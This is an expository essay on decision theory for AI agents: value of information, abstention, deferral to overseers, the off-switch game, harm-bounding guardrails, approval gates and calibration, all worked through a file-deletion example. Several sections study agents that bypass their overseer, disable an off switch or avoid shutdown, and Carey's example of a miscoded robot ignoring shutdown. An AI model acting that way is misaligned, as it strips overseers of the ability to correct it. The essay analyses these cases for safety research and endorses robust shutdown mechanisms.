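Good proved in 1967 that if an agent maximises expected utility, free information never lowers the expected utility of its choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

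Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. Suppose the US government wants total net income to be as high as possible. It can apply one tax regime to the whole country, or the best regime for each State. The second policy does at least as well in every State, so it does at least as well overall. The States correspond to the results an agent might observe, and the tax regimes to its acts. An agent that looks can choose the best act for each result, instead of having to choose one act for all of them.

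Let E₁ to Eₙ be the possible results, exactly one of which the agent will observe. Then

p(E₁)·max EU(A | E₁) + … + p(Eₙ)·max EU(A | Eₙ) ≥ max [p(E₁)·EU(A | E₁) + … + p(Eₙ)·EU(A | Eₙ)]

where "max" takes the highest value that any available act A achieves. The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is that of choosing now. If one act is best after every result, the two sides are equal, so information is worth something only if it might change what the agent does.

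Suppose the agent can run a perfect check for a backup. If it finds one, it deletes the files and gets 1 unit of utility. Otherwise it holds and gets 0. If its credence that a backup exists is p, checking has an expected utility of p, minus any utility lost by checking. If that loss is 0.2, checking is better than holding when p is above 0.2, and better than deleting without checking when p − 0.2 is greater than 100p − 99, which is true when p is below about 0.998.

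| Credence that a backup exists | Hold | Delete | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −89 | −0.10 | Hold |
| 0.97 | 0 | −2 | 0.77 | Check |
| 0.995 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.795 | Check |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.799 | Delete |

The value of information is how much having it raises the expected utility of the agent's choice. A free check is worth 0.5 at a credence of 0.5, 0.99 at a credence of 0.99, and about 0.1 at a credence of 0.999. Checking is worth most at the decision threshold, where the agent is indifferent between deleting and holding, rather than at even odds, where the agent is most uncertain about the backup.

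### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof needs several assumptions:

- Looking is free, and changes neither the agent's options nor how much it values their outcomes.
- Looking doesn't affect the facts on which the success of its acts depends.
- The agent will learn exactly one of a set of results that exclude one another.
- The agent is certain that it will conditionalize on the result and then maximise expected utility.

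*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which the first assumption fails. Someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and can find out beforehand who the novel's villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so it is rational not to look. The second assumption would fail if the backup disk were so worn that reading it might destroy the only copy.

Ahmed and Salow's counterexample to the third is a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. At a glance you can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand points at 52, you learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those numbers are odd, so your credence that the position is odd rises to 2/3, although it is even. Likewise, if the hand points at an odd number, your credence that the position is even rises to 2/3. Suppose you can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the position is odd,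 and another that pays $1 if it is even. After looking, you would always buy the losing ticket, so you should decide without looking. The example depends on how perception works, because looking would help if a glance left most of your credence on the true position.

An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility may prefer to avoid free information. Suppose an agent uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² and has a credence of 0.997 that some files are backed up. Deleting them now has a risk-weighted value of about 0.40. The agent could first read a free log entry, which has a 0.4 probability of lowering its credence to 0.994 and a 0.6 probability of raising it to 0.999. It would keep the files if its credence fell and delete them if it rose. Reading the log therefore gives it a 40% chance of gaining nothing, almost a 60% chance of a clean deletion and a 0.06% chance of losing a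 file. The risk-weighted value of that plan is only about 0.24, so the agent would rather delete the files without reading the log. An expected utility maximiser would delete them after either entry, so it wouldn't mind reading the log.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains that agents like this give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that, under the plausible existing decision rules, Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise credences, like the one that left its log unread.

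The last assumption is a problem for real software, because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general and an AI agent can at best approximate it. Neth argues that if an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, then in some situation maximising expected utility will require it to refuse free information. Uncertain evidence is less of a problem in itself, since *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to agents that update by Jeffrey's rule.

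Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle: make what you do depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. An agent doesn't have to learn the answer to do this. For example, it can run a command that deletes each file only if an identical copy is on the backup disk, and never read the output. Having such options can't leave the agent worse off, because it can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is. Even the risk-averse agent would accept a program that it could set to respond to the log in any way, because it could set the program to delete in either case.

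### Rejecting a case or passing it on

An agent that has nothing more to check can still decline to answer, as a program that reads handwriting might when given a smudged character. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when such a program should decline. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving that answer has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The program should therefore decline when p is at most 1 − c, a rule that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states for any number of possible answers.

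With two possible answers and c = 0.2, the program abstains whenever the probability it assigns to each answer is between 0.2 and 0.8. The limits of 0.2 and about 0.998 in the file example come from the same reasoning, with penalties of 99 for a wrong deletion, 1 for a wrong omission and 0.2 for checking.

Chow's rule doesn't require precise probabilities, only that they fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, any probability above 0.8 leads to the same answer, so it doesn't matter whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96. But the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors, as shown in work by Fumera and colleagues cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010).

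The single cost c also doesn't reflect how well whoever takes over will handle the particular case. Researchers on learning to defer include that person's reliability in the calculation. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. From the expert, they need only samples of decisions. If all errors are equally bad, the best rejector passes a case to the expert when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's best answer is.

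A system that follows this rule may defer even when it is confident, and answer even when it is unsure. If it is 97% confident, it should still defer to someone who is right 99.9% of the time about files from her own project. If it is 60% confident, it should answer if the only available expert would be guessing. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) notes that an expert may know things that the classifier doesn't, so she can outperform even the best possible classifier.

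### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to argue that an uncertain agent has a reason to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot wants to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know what utility U she would get from some act. It can perform the act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the act and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. Performing the act immediately stands for any way of bypassing her, including disabling the off switch.

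Suppose she knows U and allows the act exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then gives the robot U when the act is good and 0 when it is bad, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Its advantage over the better of those two is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·p(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·p(U < 0)}

The first quantity is the expected gain the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the expected loss it would avoid by not acting immediately. Both are positive if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to the value-of-information theorem, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

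Neth illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and considers every utility from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, with an average utility of 30 if she does, so asking has an expected utility of 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, asking is only slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

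In the file example, the agent could propose the deletion to an overseer who knows whether there is a backup. At a credence of 0.97, deferring to her is worth 0.97, as much as a free perfect check. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether or not a backup exists, deferring is worth

0.97 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.1 × (−99) = 0.576

or about 0.58. At an error rate of about 25%, deferring is no better than holding.

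| Overseer's error rate | Expected utility of deferring | Agent's credence in a backup after she approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.997 |
| 25% | −0.02 | 0.990 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.987 |

Once her error rate exceeds about 25%, her approval no longer raises the agent's credence above the 0.99 threshold. An agent that treated her answer as evidence would then hold off even if she approved, and would get 0. Deferring means doing what she says anyway, which can be worse than not asking. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that defers isn't treating her answer as evidence.

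The same is true of software checks. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods by which language models use their uncertainty to decide whether to abstain, ask a question or use a tool. It finds that most methods for tool use address whether to call a tool, but not how to handle errors in its output. An agent that always trusts a 30%-unreliable checker will lose 0.21 on average by using it.

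Deferring to an overseer who is right 90% of the time is better than anything the agent can do on its own, because some mistakes are 99 times as bad as others. If the agent counted all mistakes equally, it would not defer to her, because it is right 97% of the time when it says there is a backup.

### When the agent should not defer, and when it wrongly doesn't

A more confident agent may have reason to bypass its overseer. At a credence of 0.999, deleting has an expected value of 0.9, compared with about 0.89 for deferring to someone with a 10% error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, they say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in an autonomous car.

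They also consider an overseer who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β makes her less reliable. With β = 1, she would refuse 27% of safe deletions but almost never allow an unsafe one. Deferring to her at 0.97 confidence is worth about 0.71, more than deferring to someone who makes both kinds of mistake 10% of the time.

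"The Off-Switch Game" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues finds that the game's expected value is highest when the agent is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but an underconfident one is ineffective, so a designer can't make an agent both safe and useful just by making it more uncertain.

Neth objects that the agent may be unsure it will hear the human correctly. When Rob considers every utility from −10 to 90 equally likely, asking is only half a unit better than booking. A chance of just over 1% that Rob mistakes Alice's "yes" for "no", or the reverse, is enough to make booking without asking better. Buchak's rule and some rules for imprecise credences allow an agent to avoid information, and such an agent may also have no incentive to ask.

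The assumption that the human knows at least as much as the agent is also doubtful. Suppose the agent has read logs that raise its credence to 0.999, and the overseer, who hasn't seen them, would refuse every deletion. Deferring is then worth 0, and deleting is worth 0.9. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent that helps a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids being switched off because it has information that she lacks. Letting the two communicate never lowers the expected payoff, but if they can exchange only limited messages, the agent may defer less than it would with no communication.

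The most important objection for safety is that the agent's model may be wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game in which one of the robot's acts gives the human a utility of 2 or −50 with equal chances, and a safe alternative gives 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot computes 54 instead of −50. In that case, the robot ignores the human's instructions, including an instruction to shut down. She therefore has a 5% chance of losing 50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her instructions can't make up for that loss.

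If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can ask for the safe act and shut the robot down if it disobeys. Her payoff is then 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. But if the robot can avoid the state in which she can shut it down, it has an incentive to do so, which would remove the protection. Carey would rather rely on a small, verified shutdown mechanism than on all of an agent's beliefs and goals being correct. That seems right, because people are most likely to need an off switch when the agent is wrongly confident. An agent whose credence is 0.999 when it should be 0.97 will bypass the fallible overseer and expect to gain 0.9, although the deletion's expected value is −2.

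Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself.

### Blocking acts on a cautious bound

Asking about every act is impractical, and an agent that averages over its theories of the world may miss a serious danger. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that blocks an act when a cautious estimate of its probability of harm is too high. They compare it to consulting a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. An act is safe enough if even the most pessimistic member thinks it is.

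The guardrail's bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it considers. It would block almost everything if it considered absurd theories, so it excludes improbable ones. It ranks theories by their probability given the data and keeps a theory only if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it.

For example, the agent might have three theories about its backups:

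| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm from deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Backups work normally | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| The backup job often skips files | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| The backup disk is failing | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.006, so the agent's credence in a safe deletion is about 0.994, and it should delete the files if it can't check. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with a bound above 0.01. With α = 0.1, only the first theory remains, and the bound of 0.001 allows the deletion. With α = 0.02, the second theory also remains, and the bound of 0.05 blocks the deletion. With α = 0.004, all three theories remain, and the bound rises to 0.30, so the deletion is still blocked. Like the worst-case rule for imprecise credences, the guardrail uses the least favourable member of a set, and α determines the set's size.

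Misleading data can lower the probability an agent assigns to the true theory, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its starting value. Choosing an α below that level therefore always keeps the true theory in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the bound is then never lower than the true probability of harm. For example, if the true theory starts at 0.1 and δ is 0.05, that level is 0.005, so an α of 0.004 gives this guarantee with probability at least 95%.

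The guarantee depends on giving the true theory a starting probability above zero, much as Cromwell's rule recommends. In practice nobody knows that probability, so nobody can confirm that α is low enough. Someone must also specify what counts as harm, and the system must be able to estimate the probabilities of all the theories. Bengio and colleagues have a simpler bound for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the highest product of its own probability and the probability of harm if it is true, and it holds once there is enough data. But an agent's actions change what it observes, so its data will seldom be drawn this way.

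In a simulated test of the guardrails, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. If a reward exceeded a limit, the agent died and the game ended, so seeking high rewards was dangerous. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every act, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few acts and the agent often died. For intermediate values, the cautious bound performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

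A limit on the risk of each act may also be too weak for a long task. When a guardrail allowed a 10% chance of harm per act, the agent often died even though the guardrail used the true probabilities. Over 25 acts at that level of risk, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. Bengio and colleagues list as open problems how to limit excessive caution, errors in the estimated probabilities, and the possibility that an agent will learn to exploit those errors.

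### Asking before irreversible acts

Most current systems decide when to ask based on the type of action rather than a probability of harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines 15 agent systems and finds that most ask for approval of individual commands or calls. Microsoft's Agent Framework also lets an agent ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a language model reviews proposed actions and requires human approval for irreversible or potentially harmful ones. The model is also instructed to require approval when it is unsure. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents can read logs freely but must ask before submitting a workflow, unless the user has turned off all confirmations.

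The file example shows why such a simple rule can work well. If asking loses 0.2 units and the answer is reliable, an agent that always asks before deleting is at most 0.2 units worse off in expectation than one that makes the best choice for its credence, and it doesn't need to know that credence. Asking is never worthwhile when putting an act right would lose less than 0.2 units, so it makes sense to let agents read logs without permission. But the rule depends on the answers being reliable. If constant requests make the overseer careless and her error rate rises above 25%, an agent with a credence of 0.97 would do better to leave the files alone.

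An approval rule also fails if the agent can avoid it. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it, and the human can't intervene unless the agent asks. *Guarded Commits* (2026) doesn't let the agent choose whether to ask. When the agent writes code, a person must approve the change just before the irreversible step of merging it into the protected branch. The agent has no direct access to the merge credential because it could use it to bypass the approval.

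A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that people should approve consequences instead of individual calls. Its monitor keeps its own record of what the agent has done and where each file came from, so the person doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The monitor also distinguishes violations from cases where there is too little evidence to tell.

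## How accurate must the probabilities be for the choices to be good?

An agent that decides for itself which files to delete needs accurate probabilities to do well, but one that asks a reliable person before every deletion may not. Deleting a file that the agent thinks is 99.5% likely to have a backup gains half a unit on average only if about 995 in 1,000 such files really have one. Several measures of this accuracy exist, but they give different results because many errors in a probability never change a choice.

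### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p that it states, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases where it states p. Suppose an agent has rated 1,000 files. It gave 800 of them a 0.995 probability of having a backup, and 97% of those had one. It gave the other 200 a probability of 0.8, and 60% of those had one. The most common measure of such errors is the expected calibration error, or ECE. This is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, weighted by how often the forecaster states each probability. For this agent,

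ECE = 0.8 × |0.995 − 0.97| + 0.2 × |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06

The Brier score grades each forecast separately. A forecaster that states probability p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If its credence is q, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster's report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q, so the forecaster expects the lowest penalty when it reports its credence. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a lower expected penalty than reporting the credence. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty, as with the Brier score.

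Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. One example is a penalty equal to the distance between the report and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. An agent with credence 0.97 that reports p expects a penalty of 0.97(1 − p) + 0.03p = 0.97 − 0.94p, which is lowest when p = 1. Training an agent with this rule would therefore teach it to claim certainty.

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and it isn't clear how to choose among them (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023, *U-Calibration*). Choosing a rule can be seen as choosing a decision problem, because each bounded proper rule corresponds to one (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025, *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*). Suppose an operator deletes a file whenever the agent's reported probability is above 0.99, and scores the agent by the resulting utility. The agent can't improve its expected score by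 misreporting, so the rule is proper. But it isn't strictly proper, because reports of 0.6 and 0.8 both lead the operator to keep the file and so get the same score.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose 97% of files have a backup, and an agent gives every file a probability of 0.97. Kleinberg and colleagues note that any forecaster that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, so this agent is too. But it never deletes anything, so it scores 0.

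A second agent, also calibrated, reads the logs and gives 90% of the files a probability of 0.995 and the rest 0.745. It deletes the files in the first group and gains 0.5 units on each, an average of 0.45 across all files. ECE is zero for both agents, so it doesn't distinguish them. The Brier score does, because it also penalises a forecaster for failing to separate the cases. The average penalty is 0.0291 for the first agent and about 0.0235 for the second.

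*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) adds that probabilities that are calibrated overall can be miscalibrated within a group the agent could have identified. Suppose a tenth of the files rated 0.995 are on an old disk, and only 95% of those have a backup, while all the others do. The rating is right on average, since 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.995, but each deletion from the old disk loses 4 units on average. If the agent checked which disk each file was on and held off on deleting those on the old disk, it would gain an average of 0.9 units per file rated 0.995 instead of 0.5. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that probabilities be calibrated within many overlapping groups of this kind.

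### Errors that cross the threshold

As with Chow's rule for abstaining, an error in a probability makes the agent's choice worse only if it puts the probability on the wrong side of the threshold. In the file example, this happens only when the stated probability and the actual frequency are on opposite sides of 0.99.

| Stated probability | Actual frequency | Choice | Expected by the agent | Actual average | Loss from the error |
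|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.97 | Delete | +0.5 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.999 | Hold | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | Delete | +0.99 | +0.5 | 0 |

Neither ECE nor the Brier score tracks these losses closely. Stating a probability of 0.8 when the frequency is 0.6 adds 0.04 to the average Brier penalty, 64 times as much as stating 0.995 when the frequency is 0.97. Yet only the smaller error causes a loss, which is 2 units per deletion.

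Even tiny errors in a probability can lead to very bad choices when the probability is close to the threshold for acting. Hartline and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and a 49.99% chance on the other half. It never rains on the first set of days and always rains on the second. Forecasting 50% every day would be calibrated, and these forecasts differ from that by only 0.01 percentage points. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will make the wrong choice every day.

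Still, a small enough ECE limits the damage. When an error leads to the wrong choice about a file, the loss is 100 times the distance between the true frequency and 0.99. The stated probability is on the other side of 0.99, so the loss is at most 100 times the error. The average loss per file is therefore at most 100 times the ECE. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for two-way choices. An ECE of 0.001 or less guarantees that an operator loses at most 0.1 units per file to miscalibration, though the loss can be that low even with a much larger ECE. For the agent that rated 1,000 files, the limit is 6 units per file and the actual loss is 1.6.

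We can correct an agent's ratings if we know how they compare with the frequencies. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that the best rule using only a model's score is to replace each score with its matching frequency and then apply the usual threshold. The agent above should treat its 0.995 as 0.97 and hold. But recalibration can't restore information that the score leaves out, such as which disk a file is on.

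### Swap regret

Regret, in this literature, is how much less utility an agent gets than it would have got from some stated alternative way of choosing. The simplest alternative is to perform the same act every time. Suppose deleting a file is worth +1 if it has a backup and −99 if it doesn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. An agent deletes 1,000 files, of which 985 had a backup, and leaves another 1,000 alone, of which 999 had one. Its total utility is 985 − 15 × 99 = −500. Deleting all 2,000 files would have given it +400 and deleting none would have given it 0, so its regret against the best single act is 900.

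Swap regret allows a more flexible comparison. For each act, we may choose a replacement in hindsight and apply it everywhere the agent performed that act. Here it is best to hold wherever the agent deleted and delete wherever it held, which would have brought in 900. That exceeds the agent's actual total by 1,400, which is its swap regret.

In the 1990s, the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra observed that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever decisions that person faces. Trusting a forecast means choosing the act that would maximise one's expected utility if the stated probability were correct.

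If the event happens in 80% of the cases where the forecaster says 80%, the act that is best at 80% is also the best single act for those cases. Conversely, suppose the forecaster says p but the event happens with a different frequency q in those cases. Suppose also that someone must name a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. She trusts the forecast, so she names p. She would gain (p − q)² on average by naming q instead, so she has swap regret.

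Perfect calibration is exactly what a forecaster needs if it knows nothing about the people who will use its forecasts, but most of those people need less. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster that says 40% when the frequency of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. Its expected calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because each stated probability is on the same side of 50% as the frequency.

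### Guarantees for agents with different utilities

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) consider a company that sells the same medical predictions to many hospitals, which have different treatments and count different errors as serious. They propose decision calibration, which is defined for a class of loss functions that users might have and the decision rules that would be best for those losses. Predictions are decision-calibrated for the class if, for every pairing of such a loss function and rule with the same options, the average loss a user calculates from the predictions equals the average loss she actually suffers.

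Any user whose loss function is in the class gets two guarantees. She can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the class, and she knows her average loss in advance. The agent that stated 0.9999 when the frequency was 0.995 lacked the second guarantee. It chose correctly, but it expected almost twice as much as it got. Both guarantees apply to averages over many cases, not to a particular file or patient.

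Confidence calibration, a weaker standard common for classifiers, concerns only the probability of the most likely answer. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either answer or abstain at a fixed penalty, which is Chow's problem. It may be useless for other choices. Suppose a classifier gives "full backup" 0.90, "partial backup" 0.09 and "no backup" 0.01, while the true frequencies are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Its confidence in the top answer is right, but an agent that relied on the 0.01 estimate for "no backup" would lose nine times as many files as it expected.

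Calibrating the whole list of probabilities would solve this, but the data required grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Decision calibration needs far less data when users choose among a limited number of acts. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when there are only two acts.

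For yes-or-no events, some measures cover every possible user at once. U-calibration, from Kleinberg and colleagues, compares a forecaster with one that states the overall base rate in every round. The U-calibration error is the largest regret that any user with bounded utility would have from trusting the forecaster instead of the base rate. If it is small, no such user does much worse with the forecasts than she would have done with the base rate.

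This guarantee is fairly weak. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster that gives a probability of 1/4 in half of all cases, where the event never happens, and 3/4 in the other half, where it always does. Its U-calibration error is zero. But an agent that deletes a file only if the probability that deletion is safe is at least 0.99 would never delete anything based on these forecasts. It would also have deleted nothing if it had used the base rate of one half, so it has no regret in Kleinberg's sense. After recalibration, however, it could have safely deleted half the files.

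Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) measures that missed opportunity. It is the most that a user who trusts the forecasts could gain, in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, by using the actual frequency in place of each stated probability. CDL is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts, and it lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. Utilities in the file example span 100 units, so a CDL of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.1 units per file.

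The measures also differ in how quickly a forecaster can reduce the error. The rates below are average errors per forecast after T forecasts, when an adversary chooses the outcomes.

| Measure | What a low value guarantees | For whom | Rate achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Little gain from recalibrating | Anyone with bounded utility | Slightly better than T^(−1/3) |
| Decision calibration, conditional on the chosen act | Little swap regret | A specified collection of users | About 1/√T |
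| U-calibration | Little regret against the base rate | Anyone with bounded utility | 1/√T |
| CDL | Little gain from recalibrating | Anyone with bounded utility | (log T)/√T |

If a forecaster's error falls as 1/√T, halving it takes four times as many forecasts, compared with eight times as many at T^(−1/3). No method can reduce the ECE as fast as 1/√T in the worst case, which is one reason to prefer the newer measures. Even 1/√T is slow for an agent with a demanding threshold, since, ignoring constants, the error reaches 0.001 only after a million forecasts.

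These are worst-case rates, and some users can expect lower regret. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, give a single method whose total regret grows roughly as √T for every bounded proper loss but only as log T for smooth ones, such as the squared error used in the Brier score. The agent in the example wouldn't benefit from the slower growth, because deleting a file at a threshold isn't a smooth problem.

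### Testing an agent's probabilities

An operator can test an agent's 0.995 rating by checking a sample of the files that received it. If only 97% of those files had a backup, there would be about a 5% chance of checking 100 and finding a backup for every one, so that result would be good evidence that the true rate is higher than 97%. Equally good evidence that the rate is above 99% would require about 300 checks with no missing backups. But even if the true rate were exactly 99.5%, the agent would have only a 22% chance of passing that test, so a fair test has to be larger and allow for some failures.

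This assumes that many files receive the same rating. A model that outputs 0.99512 for one file and 0.99487 for the next may never repeat a number, and nobody can observe a frequency from a single case. Rossellini and colleagues conclude that ECE is "actionable", because a low value guarantees good decisions, but not "testable", because in many practical cases no finite sample can reliably estimate it. We can estimate distance from calibration, the average amount the forecasts would have to change to become calibrated, but a low value doesn't guarantee good decisions. It is tiny for the forecaster whose 50.01% and 49.99% lead to the wrong choice every day.

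Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise, the Cutoff Calibration Error. It multiplies the average error of the forecasts in each interval of probabilities by the share of forecasts that fall in it, and takes the largest absolute value of this product over all intervals. In the example of the 1,000 files, the product is 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02 for the interval above 0.99 and 0.06 for the interval from 0 to 1. The sampling error falls at a rate of 1/√T. A low Cutoff Calibration Error guarantees that a user who acts on a threshold could gain little from any adjustment of the forecasts that never reverses their order.

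The proviso excludes odd policies such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. In 100 simulated runs, in which the model's fit to the data varied at random, low values of ECE and of the new measure were associated with low losses, while distance from calibration predicted losses poorly. Recalibrating with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve to the observed frequencies, keeps the error on the new measure within a known bound. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, can leave a large error however much data there is.

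*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some compromise is unavoidable. Its example is a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every forecast in a finite sample is different, so someone with hindsight could replace each one with the actual outcome and gain at least 1/9 per case in the number-naming problem above. A measure that limits swap regret for everyone who acts on the exact forecasts must therefore give an error of at least 1/9 on every sample, although the true calibration error is zero.

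Their solution leaves the swaps unrestricted and changes how people use the forecasts. A user rounds each probability to a grid, so that many cases share a value, and acts on the rounded value. An older measure based on simple rounding can be tested only at a rate of T^(−1/3). Their new measure, the Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, can be tested at close to the best possible rate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) also claims both properties for another measure, rankECE. If the impossibility proof is right, rankECE can't limit full swap regret for users who act on exact forecasts.

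Rounding is a serious problem for an agent whose threshold for deleting is 0.99. The simple version uses about T^(1/3) grid points for T cases, so a million cases give a grid with steps of 0.01. An agent that rounds down to this grid treats both 0.991 and 0.999 as 0.99, which leaves it indifferent between deleting and holding.

### The optimiser's curse

When an agent compares many acts rather than considering one, choosing the one that looks best introduces another error. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that if an agent takes its estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate, it should expect that option to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

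Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is the true value plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so the agent expects to gain about 1.54 and gains nothing. With three options, the figure is about 0.85. If the ten options are instead folders the agent might delete, each worth −0.5, the highest estimate will average about +1.04, so the agent will usually delete a folder when it should hold off.

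If the options really differ, some of the apparent advantage is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for programs that propose several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. With K candidates, normal errors and a fresh set of tests, the measured gain overstates the true gain by

(1 − h²)·σ·κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, 1.54 for ten. If the real differences are as large as the noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, then h² is 0.5 and σ is about 1.41. The winner appears to be about 2.18 better than the average candidate but is only 1.09 better.

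The problem can arise even with a single option if the agent acts only when its estimate is favourable. Suppose a change would do one unit of harm and the measurement noise again has a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is above zero about 16% of the time, and in those cases it overstates the change's value by 1.53 units on average.

Unbiased estimates can still be subject to the curse because they may not be calibrated. Estimates are unbiased if, among options with the same true value, they average out to that value. They are calibrated if the options given the same estimate have true values that average out to it. A disproportionate number of the folders that look best were overestimated, so the estimates are not calibrated even though they are unbiased.

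To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler use a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates further. Suppose an agent expects options to be worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the ranking reverses. If all estimates are equally noisy, the ranking stays the same, but the best option may no longer look better than holding.

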